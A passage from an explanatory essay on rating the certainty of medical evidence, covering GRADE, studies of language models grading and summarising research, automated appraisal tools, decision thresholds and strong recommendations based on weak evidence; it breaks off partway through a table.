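
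The test of the stated grades was also harsh. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database that automatically scores trials for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked these trials against one another and labelled roughly the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A readout can learn that convention from 14,425 examples, but a model that has seen at most eight can hardly guess it. The models also saw only the sentence, with no details of the trial. Even someone with years of GRADE experience couldn't grade "The drug lowered relapse compared with placebo" from the sentence alone. The instructions required one of the four grades, so the models could not reply that they had too little information.

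The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could grade studies it had read, and the study tested no frontier model. It is still a good reason to distrust a grade that a model gives a claim without seeing the underlying studies, because a model can supply a baseless grade if a doctor insists on one.

Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the models represent evidence strength separately from truth. The data included 395 medical practices that had been standard until a randomised trial overturned them, so some claims were false despite apparently strong support. In a set of claims where evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the part of the activations that predicted grade predicted truth no better than chance. This is consistent with separate representations, but it is only weak support because the strong and weak claims came from different sources. The readout distinguished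 their grades almost perfectly, which suggests that it was detecting the source.

### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Most people who use an assistant never ask for a grade and judge certainty from the wording of the answer. Under GRADE's standard wording, changing "may lower" to "lowers" in a summary in effect raises the rating from low to high.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for conclusions broader than those in the original texts. Three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Some chatbots were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise as people who had summarised research, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical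 details* reports that models asked to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models asked only to summarise. Newer models also did worse than older ones.

Suppose a paper reports that, among 300 patients under 50, a drug lowered relapse over three months. The unqualified summary "The drug lowers relapse" leaves out the number of patients, their age and the length of the trial. A panel would need those details to consider rating down the evidence for imprecision or indirectness.

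The psychologist Matt Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on its purpose. Any short summary has to leave something out, and scientists leave things out too. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) gives "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as an example of how researchers describe their own findings. The study found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such sentences differently. A patient may take the sentence about statins to cover everyone if they don't know the limits that a specialist may fill in from memory.

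Grawitch's point is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a paper is about, but much weaker for a doctor choosing a treatment, who needs the details that the summary dropped. The follow-up study examined how people and models read general claims, not how often summaries produce them, so it doesn't show whether the original error rates still hold. The original study used models from 2025 or earlier, so its percentages may not apply to the best models of late 2026.

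### Tools that rate the evidence

Grading a claim without seeing the studies behind it is close to impossible, but a program that receives the studies can assess the evidence. URSE partly automates an adapted version of GRADE. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested it on 115 Cochrane reviews, and URSE's overall rating matched that of human raters in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. That equals the highest kappa that Hartling and colleagues found between pairs of experienced reviewers.

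URSE was most accurate on tasks close to counting. Its accuracy was 97% for imprecision, which it judged by the number of participants, and 90% for I², but 73% for risk of bias. The first two tasks were easier partly because the adapted scheme had simplified them, whereas Core GRADE judges imprecision and inconsistency against the panel's chosen threshold. The study concludes that full automation would be inappropriate because GRADE depends on judgement and on understanding how researchers produced the evidence.

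*A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* left the judgement of individual studies to people. Reviewers rated each study for risk of bias and indirectness, and fixed rules then combined these ratings with measures of how much the results differed. The overall rating produced by the rules matched the reviewers' own in 96% of comparisons that involved more than one study. The two projects differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the gap between 96% and 63.2% suggests that combining the ratings is easier than judging the studies, which causes most of the disagreement.

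Language models can attempt that harder part, but they are hard to test because people disagree so much. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of cases for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and 70% for the effect of sticking to it. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* compared ChatGPT-o3, a panel of human raters and the original reviewers.

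| Raters compared | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o3 and the panel | 0.33 |
| Original review authors and the panel | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT-o3 and the original review authors | 0.14 |

The model agreed with the panel about as well as the original authors did. But the panel and the authors agreed poorly with each other (0.28), so neither group is a reliable standard for marking the model's answers.

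One response is to use a model as an extra rater. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024) had five models apply a checklist for assessing the methods of systematic reviews. Individual people matched the human consensus on 89% of items, and the best model matched it on 74%. The researchers then accepted a rating only when one person and one model agreed, and sent every other item to a second person. The accepted ratings matched the consensus 91% to 95% of the time, and 27% to 30% of items went to the second person.

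That arrangement could save a lot of work, though the accepted items were probably the easier ones. The comparison also favored the people, because their ratings had helped form the consensus. On a harder task, judging how closely a trial resembled ordinary care, the person and the model disagreed on more than 70% of items, so the arrangement would have saved little time. The five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date.

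The GRADE Working Group is building its own tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool applies written decision rules to each reason for rating down the certainty of evidence. The team derived the rules from official guidance, and GRADE experts checked them. The tool's seven design principles include transparency and human oversight. The team is still evaluating a first version and will seek the working group's formal approval after revising it. The team plans to add generative AI features later.

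Written rules avoid some of the problems with a language model's grade, because the same inputs always produce the same rating and a reader who disagrees with it can find the rule that produced it. But somebody still has to supply the inputs, and a rule can only cover differences that its writers anticipated. For example, a rule that rated down for every difference in age would wrongly mark down most drug trials, and a rule that ignored age would miss the few cases where it matters.

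In *GRADE Meets AI*, Guyatt (2026) describes a separate AI instrument that his group is developing for Core GRADE. So far, people have had to specify the question, the source of the baseline risk, the threshold, the smallest important difference for each outcome, the statistical model, how much of the evidence can come from trials at high risk of bias before the rating drops, and which subgroups to examine. Guyatt wants the instrument to justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. He expects AI to make the work much easier, but only with substantial input from someone who understands the method well.

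The case for human judgement is stronger for some items on this list than for others. The smallest important difference depends on what patients value, so a model that chose it alone would be making a value judgement on their behalf. Choosing a statistical model is a technical task that software might learn to do well. Guyatt also argues that weighing evidence, values, cost and fairness to reach a recommendation is well beyond current AI, though he offers no test of this and accepts that it may change. Better models would not remove the need for human input on values, because even a model that perfectly predicted a panel's choice would not have the panel's responsibility for it.

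### How readers respond to stated certainty

A well-founded rating helps only if readers respond to it sensibly. Tayebi Arasteh cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, *What large language models know and what people think they know*, as evidence that a model's explanation can make readers more confident than the model's internal estimate warrants. A well-written explanation may therefore make readers more confident in a claim that is no better supported.

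Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested stated certainty and explanations together in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims each. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents participants could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no real explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

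| Situation | Participants who used the AI verdict |
|---|---|
| Verdict correct | 73% |
| Verdict incorrect | 36% |
| Certainty above 50% | 63% |
| Certainty below 50% | 47% |

People relied more on the system when its stated certainty was high, by 16 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the system was wrong as often at high certainty as at low. This made the percentages useless for judging which verdicts were right, but participants had no way of knowing that. If readers treat a model's grades for medical evidence the same way, a grade with no information in it could still change what they do.

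The explanations made no clear difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But they led people to read less. In the two groups given explanations, 55% and 57% opened every document, compared with 83% in the group without them. Some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the system's reasoning, while others found the explanations of uncertainty confusing.

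The documents seem to have mattered most. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions and the stated certainty in 31%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside pages. Warren and colleagues partly attribute the difference to placing the documents in the same window as the verdict. The task may also have encouraged reading, since participants had up to five minutes per claim and only had to evaluate the system, while a doctor between appointments has less time and other things to do.

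Warren and colleagues suggest that access to evidence helped participants judge the system critically. This is plausible, since participants followed correct verdicts twice as often as incorrect ones. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much that access improved anyone's decisions.

An AI research assistant could apply the idea by showing the relevant passage from each trial beside its claim. A doctor who read "The drug lowers relapse" would see that the trial had 300 patients, all under 50, and lasted three months. But readers can see a passage without knowing whether to trust it. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, most often statistics. They tended to find a document more credible if it contained numbers, even though they didn't know where the numbers came from.

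## How certainty and the cost of error together set the strength of a decision

A doctor who has read the trials behind the claim that a drug lowers relapse still has to decide whether to prescribe it. Guideline panels face a similar decision after rating the evidence.

Under *Core GRADE 7*, a panel begins this step by using evidence about what patients value to choose the smallest change in each outcome that patients would consider important. It then weighs three primary considerations: the certainty of evidence, patients' values, and the balance of benefits, harms and burdens. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel advises on policy for a whole population.

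Suppose the relapse drug prevents 10 relapses in every 100 patients and makes 30 drowsy. For an individual patient, the panel asks whether preventing the relapses is worth the drowsiness, how much patients would disagree about that, and how sure it is of both figures. A health service must also ask whether it can afford the drug, whether rural clinics can supply it, and whether poorer patients would miss out.

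Panels should state the values behind their advice. Andrews and colleagues describe a panel that recommended clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke. These drugs improve long-term recovery but cause more immediate bleeding, some of it fatal. Directly below the recommendation, the panel explained that it had given more weight to long-term recovery. Panels can also describe the patients who could reasonably choose differently. UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, suggests surgery for most healthy people with achalasia, a swallowing disorder, but says that those who want to avoid an operation and can accept a higher initial failure rate can reasonably have the muscle stretched instead.

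Panels using Core GRADE generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they make conditional recommendations, except in special circumstances that the next section covers. This guidance does not specify how much certainty a particular decision needs.

### The action threshold

In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer published a formula for the simplest case. They wanted to know how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests, but their reasoning works for any claim that is either true or false.

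Let p be the probability that the claim is true, C the net cost of acting on it if it is false, and L the net loss from ignoring it if it is true. L is a net figure because patients put up with the side effects even when the drug works. Acting is a mistake only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Ignoring the claim is a mistake only if it is true, so the expected cost of that is p × L. Acting is the better choice when

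(1 − p) × C < p × L

Adding p × C to both sides gives C < p × (C + L), and therefore

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the original version as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. This is the same formula, with B in place of L and H in place of C. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so it is one half when both are equally bad.

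A panel with weak evidence can rarely put a single figure on p. It can instead represent its low certainty as a wide range of plausible values and compare that range with the threshold. The table shows this comparison for two versions of the relapse drug, using invented costs.

| | Cheap, mild drug; relapse often fatal | Drug that can damage the liver; relapse mild |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false claim (C) | 1 | 20 |
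| Loss from ignoring a true claim (L) | 20 | 1 |
| Action threshold | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Plausible range for p | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Expected cost of prescribing, from bottom to top of range | 0.9 to 0.3 | 3.0 to 0.2 |
| Expected cost of not prescribing, from bottom to top of range | 2 to 14 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

The evidence for the mild drug is poor, and the claim may well be false. But prescribing it is still better at every point in the range, so the doctor can act firmly. The claim about the liver-damaging drug is much more likely to be true, but its range includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the evidence doesn't settle whether to prescribe it.

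If the doctor has to choose today, she could use the middle of the range, 0.92. At that value, prescribing the liver-damaging drug has an expected loss of 1.6, against 0.92 for withholding it. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule: pick the option with the least bad worst case. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", though he allows that it may suit some decisions. Here both rules favour prescribing the mild drug and withholding the liver-damaging one, but better evidence could easily reverse the decision to withhold.

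### What the formula leaves out

The claim "the drug lowers relapse" is true whether the drug prevents one relapse in a hundred patients or twenty, but L differs greatly between the two cases. Djulbegovic and colleagues offer a version of the threshold that accounts for the size of the effect. They developed it for conditions such as recurrent blood clots, where the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. The original formula would count that event twice.

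In their version, treatment is worthwhile when the patient's untreated risk, multiplied by the share of that risk the drug removes, exceeds the harm of treatment. If the relapse drug cuts the risk by a third, and its side effects are as bad as 3 relapses per 100 patients, the threshold is an untreated risk of

3 ÷ ⅓ = 9 relapses per 100

A patient who considers the side effects twice as bad has a threshold of 18 in 100. If both patients have an untreated risk of 12 in 100, this patient should refuse the drug and the other should take it, even though they agree on all the evidence.

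A drug that works on average can also fail in a particular patient. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the original formula, which covers only the risk of a wrong diagnosis, to include the risk that treatment fails. Someone using the original formula therefore has to average L over the patients the drug helps and those it doesn't.

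Doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones. Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people have used the wrong formula or left out patients' values, and partly because people don't simply minimise expected loss. Other versions of the model include regret, for instance. A doctor who departs from the formula may not be making a mistake, since a patient may reasonably mind being harmed by a drug more than being harmed by the illness.

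The formula also totals costs regardless of who bears them. Suppose a hospital switches to a cheaper drug because of a false claim that it works equally well. The hospital may calculate C as close to zero because the patients bear the harm. This is partly why GRADE's list includes equity and acceptability, but nobody has a good way to measure them on the same scale as a relapse.

### Checking first, and acting in stages

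The doctor usually has a third option: to find out more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaced the single threshold with two. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of treatment.

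A doctor might test an AI-derived claim by reading the original trials. Suppose this catches 90% of false claims but also leads the doctor to reject 10% of true ones. Take 100 claims about drugs as risky as the liver-damaging one, of which 90 are true, and count a loss of 1 for each true claim rejected and 20 for each false claim accepted. Without checking, the best policy is to ignore them all, for a loss of 90. With checking, the doctor accepts 81 true claims and 1 false one, and rejects 9 true and 9 false ones, for a loss of 29. Checking therefore reduces the loss by 61, or 0.61 per claim, before counting the doctor's time. A claim that passes has a probability of about 0.99 of being true, which is above the threshold of 0.95.

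The same check can be useless for the mild drug. If p is 0.4, a claim that fails the check still has a 7% chance of being true, which is above the 5% threshold, so the doctor would prescribe the drug whatever the check showed. If p is 0.1, a failed check lowers it to about 1%, so checking could change the decision. Even then, the doctor could start the drug today and read the trials this evening.

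Checking is worth more when more patients depend on the answer. If the effort of reading the trials counts as 5 on this scale, it isn't worthwhile for one patient on the liver-damaging drug, but it is for ten. This is a good argument for having a panel read the trials once on behalf of every doctor. The action threshold stays the same, because C and L both grow with the number of patients.

Making a decision reversible lowers C. If the doctor could stop the liver-damaging drug before it did lasting harm, C might fall from 20 to 2 and the threshold from 0.95 to 0.67. Every value from 0.85 to 0.99 would then favour prescribing. But this only works if the harm shows up early and stops when the drug does. Flecainide met neither condition, because the harm was sudden death and patients had seemed to be doing well once their extra heartbeats disappeared.

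Panels can apply the same caution by recommending that a treatment be used only in research. Andrews and colleagues describe this as an option for a promising treatment that has appreciable harms or costs and too little evidence of benefit. Recommending against the treatment outright might discourage the studies that would settle the question.

Rentosertib, an AI-discovered drug for lung scarring, has gone through such stages. Developers normally test a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a few people to see whether it is safe (phase 1), in a larger group to look for early signs of benefit (phase 2), and in a still larger group to test whether it works (phase 3). Rentosertib's developer, Insilico Medicine, announced in September 2026 that the first patient had started treatment in a phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if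 things went well.

At each stage, the claim that rentosertib helps only had to be likely enough to justify the next trial. If the claim is false, a trial wastes money and exposes a limited number of closely supervised volunteers to harm, whereas approving the drug could harm far more people. The trials also make it less important to judge the AI's reasoning, because the evidence now comes from patients. But if the drug works, people with the disease will have gone without it for years while the trials were run.

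Reliance on the research assistant can increase in the same stages. An unsourced claim may justify only half an hour of reading the literature, while sound trials may justify discussing the drug with a patient and then prescribing it.

### Whether evidence can be judged apart from the cost of error

GRADE asks panels to rate the evidence separately from deciding what to do, but an argument in Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) suggests that this is impossible. Because no evidence proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Since judging how bad a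 mistake would be is an ethical matter, Rudner concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

Blunt, in *Strength of Recommendation*, applies this argument to GRADE, and objects that such schemes turn a rating of the evidence directly into a strength of recommendation. A doctor should be far surer before recommending a leg amputation than before recommending an aspirin for a headache. Weak evidence might therefore justify a strong recommendation to take the aspirin, while better evidence might not justify the amputation. The objection applies to the 1979 Canadian scheme, but less to GRADE, whose panels also weigh harms and values. It has some force against Core GRADE, because low certainty there leads by default to conditional advice for aspirin and amputation alike.

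Jeffrey accepted Rudner's reasoning but rejected his premise that scientists accept hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe can't serve both. Even the stricter standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey would have the laboratory report the probability that the batch is safe and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own threshold.

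Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he listed this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that textbooks state the laws of physics without saying how probable they are.

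Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that it arises long before anyone reports a result. For example, toxicologists who compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals have to choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and in any given experiment they can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

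Even the raw data can depend on such choices. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, or none, and examined slides of their livers after two years. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Douglas notes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that Maine weakened its water standards based on an industry-sponsored re-reading. Misjudging a doubtful slide can lead to too little regulation if the rat had cancer, or too much if it didn't. A regulator who sees only the final cancer rate can't undo the choices made in reading the slides.

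Douglas thinks that values matter only in deciding how much evidence is enough, and that scientists should discuss those decisions openly. In Douglas's view, values are not themselves evidence, so wanting dioxin to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, comes to a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments, partly because they have to communicate their results in a particular form.

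Douglas's case is convincing for the slides, where the people using the result can't see the judgements behind it. Rudner's regress seems less serious in practice. If the vet would act at any probability above 0.9, the decision is the same whether the laboratory's estimate should have been 0.97 or 0.98. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability works well enough unless the estimate is close to someone's threshold for acting.

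Jeffrey's advice especially suits AI assistants, because an assistant often can't identify the decision its answer will support. Somebody still has to decide when a model should answer and when it should decline. For instance, the net score on the AA-Omniscience test adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one, and gives zero for declining, so a model gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. A doctor for whom a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right one is good would want the model to decline unless it was at least 90% sure.

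### Values in GRADE's own thresholds

The threshold used to rate certainty depends on what people value. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an imaginary treatment that prevents 1.3 strokes per 100 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 2.0. If the treatment is cheap and has no serious side effects, a panel might recommend it even if it prevented only 0.5 strokes per 100 patients. The whole interval is above that threshold, so certainty is high. If the treatment also causes 0.5 heart attacks per 100 patients, the panel might require it to prevent at least 1 stroke. The same interval now crosses the threshold, so certainty falls to moderate and the recommendation will probably be weak.

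Money can have the same effect. Hultcrantz and colleagues consider ticagrelor, a drug that may prevent one death a year among 100 people who have had a heart attack. A rich country might have high certainty that this benefit justifies the price. A poor country would have to give up other care to afford the drug, so it might require at least ten deaths prevented, and could have high certainty that ticagrelor falls short.

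So values do enter the certainty rating, but mainly through the choice of question, which readers can see and change if the panel states its threshold. Someone who thinks 0.5 strokes is the right threshold even with the heart attacks can compare it with the same interval and get a different rating without re-reviewing the trials. GRADE's other conventions are harder to undo, because few readers would know how to recalculate a rating with different ones. The usual 95% interval reflects a view about how often it is acceptable to be wrong, and so does the number of weaknesses that makes a trial high-risk.

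The people who will live with the result should choose the threshold where possible. Hultcrantz and colleagues describe patients with an irregular heartbeat who are considering a blood thinner. Depending on how they feel about the risk of bleeding, they might take the drug only if it prevents at least 1, 2, 3 or more strokes per 100 patients. A panel relies on evidence about typical values because it can't ask every patient, but an AI assistant can ask the individual patient. If it doesn't, it should give its answer for several thresholds instead of choosing one without saying so.

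### Certainty of net benefit

*Defining certainty of net benefit* (Alper, Oettgen and colleagues, 2019) proposes that panels directly rate how certain they are that a drug does more good than harm. The panel chooses the important outcomes, without counting any twice, and weights each by how much it matters to patients. It then multiplies each effect by its weight, adds the results, and calculates a confidence interval for the total. If the interval includes zero, the panel lowers its certainty rating.

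Suppose the relapse drug prevents 10 relapses per 100 patients (interval 7 to 13) and makes 30 drowsy (interval 20 to 40). If the two estimates are independent, the width of the combined interval is the square root of the sum of their squared widths.

| Importance of drowsiness, if a relapse counts as 1 | Net benefit per 100 patients, in relapses prevented | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 3.8 to 10.2 |
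| 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −3.2 to 5.2 |
| 0.4 | −2 | −7 to 3 |

Even if the trials were faultless and certainty were high for both outcomes, the panel could be sure of a net benefit only for patients who don't much mind being drowsy. After calculating the total, the panel checks each outcome that could change the result for bias and the other reasons to rate down. It then repeats the calculation across the range of weights that patients might reasonably hold. If that range runs from 0.1 to 0.4, certainty of net benefit is not high, so the panel would make only a conditional recommendation.

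Alper and colleagues suggest that panels might make strong recommendations for a treatment only when there is high certainty of net benefit, but make strong recommendations against one with only moderate certainty of net harm. They base this on the principle that doctors should first do no harm. This treats a harmful action as a worse mistake than a missed benefit, which is the kind of judgement Rudner had in mind. It won't suit every decision, such as the one about the mild drug and the often fatal relapse, where failing to treat is by far the worse mistake.

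The proposal makes a difficult judgement easier to follow. Hultcrantz and colleagues doubt that many people can weigh thresholds for several outcomes at once in their heads. But Alper and colleagues had not tested the proposal when they published it, and it is not official GRADE guidance. The calculation assumes that the effects are independent, so the true interval may be wider if they are correlated. Cost or equity can still change the final advice. Alper and colleagues would let panels report certainty of net benefit alongside the usual rating or in its place. Reporting both seems better, because a patient who minds drowsiness more than the panel assumed needs the separate figures to redo the calculation.

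### Grades or probabilities

An action threshold is a probability, but GRADE rates certainty in words, so a doctor whose threshold is 0.95 can't tell whether "moderate" is enough. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) make versions of this complaint in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, arguing that GRADE has no rule for what grade a recommendation needs and no method for combining a grade with patients' values and costs. They also point out that the grades only rank evidence. The step from high to moderate may not be the same size as the step from moderate to low, although a fault such as poor blinding lowers the rating by one level in either case.

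Some of this criticism is aimed at an older definition, under which high certainty meant that further research was unlikely to change anyone's confidence. The newer definition at least makes clear what a panel is certain of. But it doesn't give a probability for "moderate", so the complaint about combining grades with values still applies.

Mercuri and colleagues also argue that confidence depends on prior knowledge. If doctors understand how a drug works and have long experience with similar ones, a single observational study may reasonably convince them, while a single large trial of a drug that nobody understands may not, even though GRADE would normally rate the trial higher. A probability can take prior knowledge into account, but that knowledge can be wrong. Doctors had a plausible explanation of why flecainide should prevent deaths, but the drug killed people. A panel that gave the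 explanation much weight would have been more confident in the drug.

Probabilities can also obscure how little evidence supports them. A doctor might put the chance that a drug works at 50% because ten good trials were evenly divided, or because nobody has studied it. If the doctor must decide now, the threshold formula gives the same answer in both cases. But one more trial would teach the doctor much more about the unstudied drug, and a grade for the certainty of the evidence shows that difference. For an AI-derived claim, a range of probabilities with the reasons for its width would keep most of the advantages of both probabilities and grades, as long as the range came from evidence and not from the model's unsupported assertion.

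The 2024 follow-up of Cochrane reviews comes closest to converting grades into probabilities. In it, 93% of high-certainty estimates and 75% of very low certainty estimates held up. An estimate can hold up without being true, but if these percentages were treated as probabilities of being true, even very low certainty would be enough for the mild drug, which has a threshold of 5%. High certainty would fall just short of the 95% needed for the drug that damages the liver.

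## How panels decide when certainty is low and stakes are high

Under the action threshold, a doctor should prescribe a cheap, mild drug for an often fatal relapse even if the evidence is very weak. A guideline panel would normally be more cautious about telling every doctor to do so. *Core GRADE 7* calls for conditional recommendations when certainty is low, except in special circumstances.

A discordant recommendation is a strong recommendation that rests on low or very low certainty evidence. GRADE's developers have identified five situations in which a panel can reasonably make one. MAGICapp's help page for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, lists them in a table that Guyatt supplied.

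| Situation | Certainty about benefit | Certainty about harm | Strong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening illness | Low or very low | Any | For the treatment |
| Uncertain benefit, certain harm | Low or very low | High or moderate | Against the treatment |
| Apparently equal benefit, one option clearly safer or cheaper | Low or very low | High or moderate | For the safer or cheaper option |
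| Known equal benefit, one option possibly riskier | High or moderate | Low or very low | Against the possibly riskier option |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Any | Low or very low | Against the treatment |

Avian influenza kills many of the people who catch it, and no other effective treatment was available when WHO considered the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The evidence came from patients with seasonal flu, so it was indirect and of low certainty. WHO still strongly recommended the drug because it might save lives and its side effects were tolerable.

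Azathioprine combined with prednisone was once a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. An international panel recommended against the combination because its benefit was uncertain and it was known to cause substantial harm.

The evidence that treatments work equally well can itself be uncertain. One kind of stomach lymphoma is linked to infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. Low-certainty evidence suggests that antibiotics against the infection clear the lymphoma about as often as radiotherapy or removal of the stomach. The antibiotics are clearly cheaper and less harmful, so UpToDate strongly recommended trying them first.

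Panels were sure that several anticoagulants prevent clots about equally well, but they were not sure whether the drugs cause harm in pregnancy. Indirect evidence suggested that some newer ones, such as rivaroxaban, might harm the unborn child, so a panel recommended against the newer drugs for women who were pregnant or planning to be.

Testosterone treatment is an example where the possible harm is catastrophic. It probably improves quality of life in men with low testosterone, but low-certainty evidence suggests that it makes prostate cancer spread. The US-based Endocrine Society recommended against testosterone treatment for men with prostate cancer.

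In four of the five situations, the panel uses weak evidence to avoid a harm or a cost. The lymphoma panel did recommend a treatment, but it chose antibiotics because they were safer than the alternatives. A panel can strongly recommend an unproven treatment to patients who could otherwise go without it only when their illness is life-threatening.

### The regret test

According to MAGICapp, in all five situations the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved its advice wrong. If oseltamivir turned out to be useless against avian influenza, patients would have taken a fairly safe drug for nothing. If rivaroxaban turned out to be harmless in pregnancy, women would have taken another drug that worked just as well.

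The test is harder to apply to azathioprine and prednisone, because the panel would have had much to regret if the combination had turned out to save many lives. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) describes this situation more narrowly, as one in which weak evidence suggests only a modest benefit. That limits how much patients can lose if the panel is wrong.

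Without such a limit, two of the exceptions can support opposite recommendations on evidence of the same certainty. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, give the example of amphotericin for a life-threatening fungal infection. Amphotericin is certainly more toxic than the alternative, itraconazole, and only low-certainty evidence suggests that it prevents more deaths. Azathioprine and prednisone also had a certain harm and an uncertain benefit, but a panel strongly recommended amphotericin because the possible benefit was survival. The panel could not have used the certainty ratings alone to decide which exception applied, and had to compare the size of the two possible mistakes, as the action threshold requires.

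Another weakness of the exception for life-threatening illness is that it applies however uncertain the evidence about harm is. Before the CAST trial showed that flecainide killed people, a panel could have used this exception to recommend the drug after a heart attack. A panel can reduce this risk by reserving the exception for patients who are likely to die without treatment, as many with avian influenza are. Most of the people in CAST were not close to death, so they had far more to lose from an unexpected harm.

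Some strong recommendations based on weak evidence turn out to be wrong. In 2012, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group that writes guidelines on severe infection, strongly recommended that doctors aim for fixed targets during the first six hours of treating certain patients, including targets for the pressure in a large vein near the heart and the amount of oxygen in the blood there. The panel rated the evidence as low quality. Much of the enthusiasm for the targets came from a 2001 trial of 263 patients at one hospital, in which 31% of patients treated to the targets died, compared with 47% of the others.

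Three later trials, with more than 4,000 patients in total, found that the approach saved no more lives than usual care. The campaign dropped those two targets from its 2016 guideline. The trials also did not find that the targets had increased deaths, so the main losses were unnecessary catheters and intensive care. The original advice was therefore wrong but defensible under the regret test.

WHO's reversal on antibody drugs for COVID-19 is a different case, because its original advice was only conditional.

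### How often panels do it

Discordant recommendations are common, but how common depends heavily on the definition. Qureshi, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations*, examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 US medical societies published from 2019 to 2023. Of the 2,303 strong recommendations, 73% lacked evidence rated strong. This includes 34% with moderate evidence, which is normally enough for a strong recommendation under GRADE. Another 20% had weak or very weak evidence, and 20% had no evidence or no rating. By GRADE's definition, between 20% and 40% of the strong recommendations were discordant, depending on how many of the unrated ones rested on weak evidence.

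Other researchers have counted only strong recommendations based on low or very low certainty evidence, sometimes including those with missing evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) reports this count for WHO. Alexander's doctoral thesis, *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (2015), checks whether each discordant recommendation fits one of the five exceptions. Chong and colleagues studied 202 recommendations in Irish national guidelines, and Yao and colleagues studied US guidelines on heart disease and cancer. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines*, compared guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine with guidelines by GRADE's developers.

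| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Evidence counted as too weak | Share of strong recommendations | Number that fit an exception |
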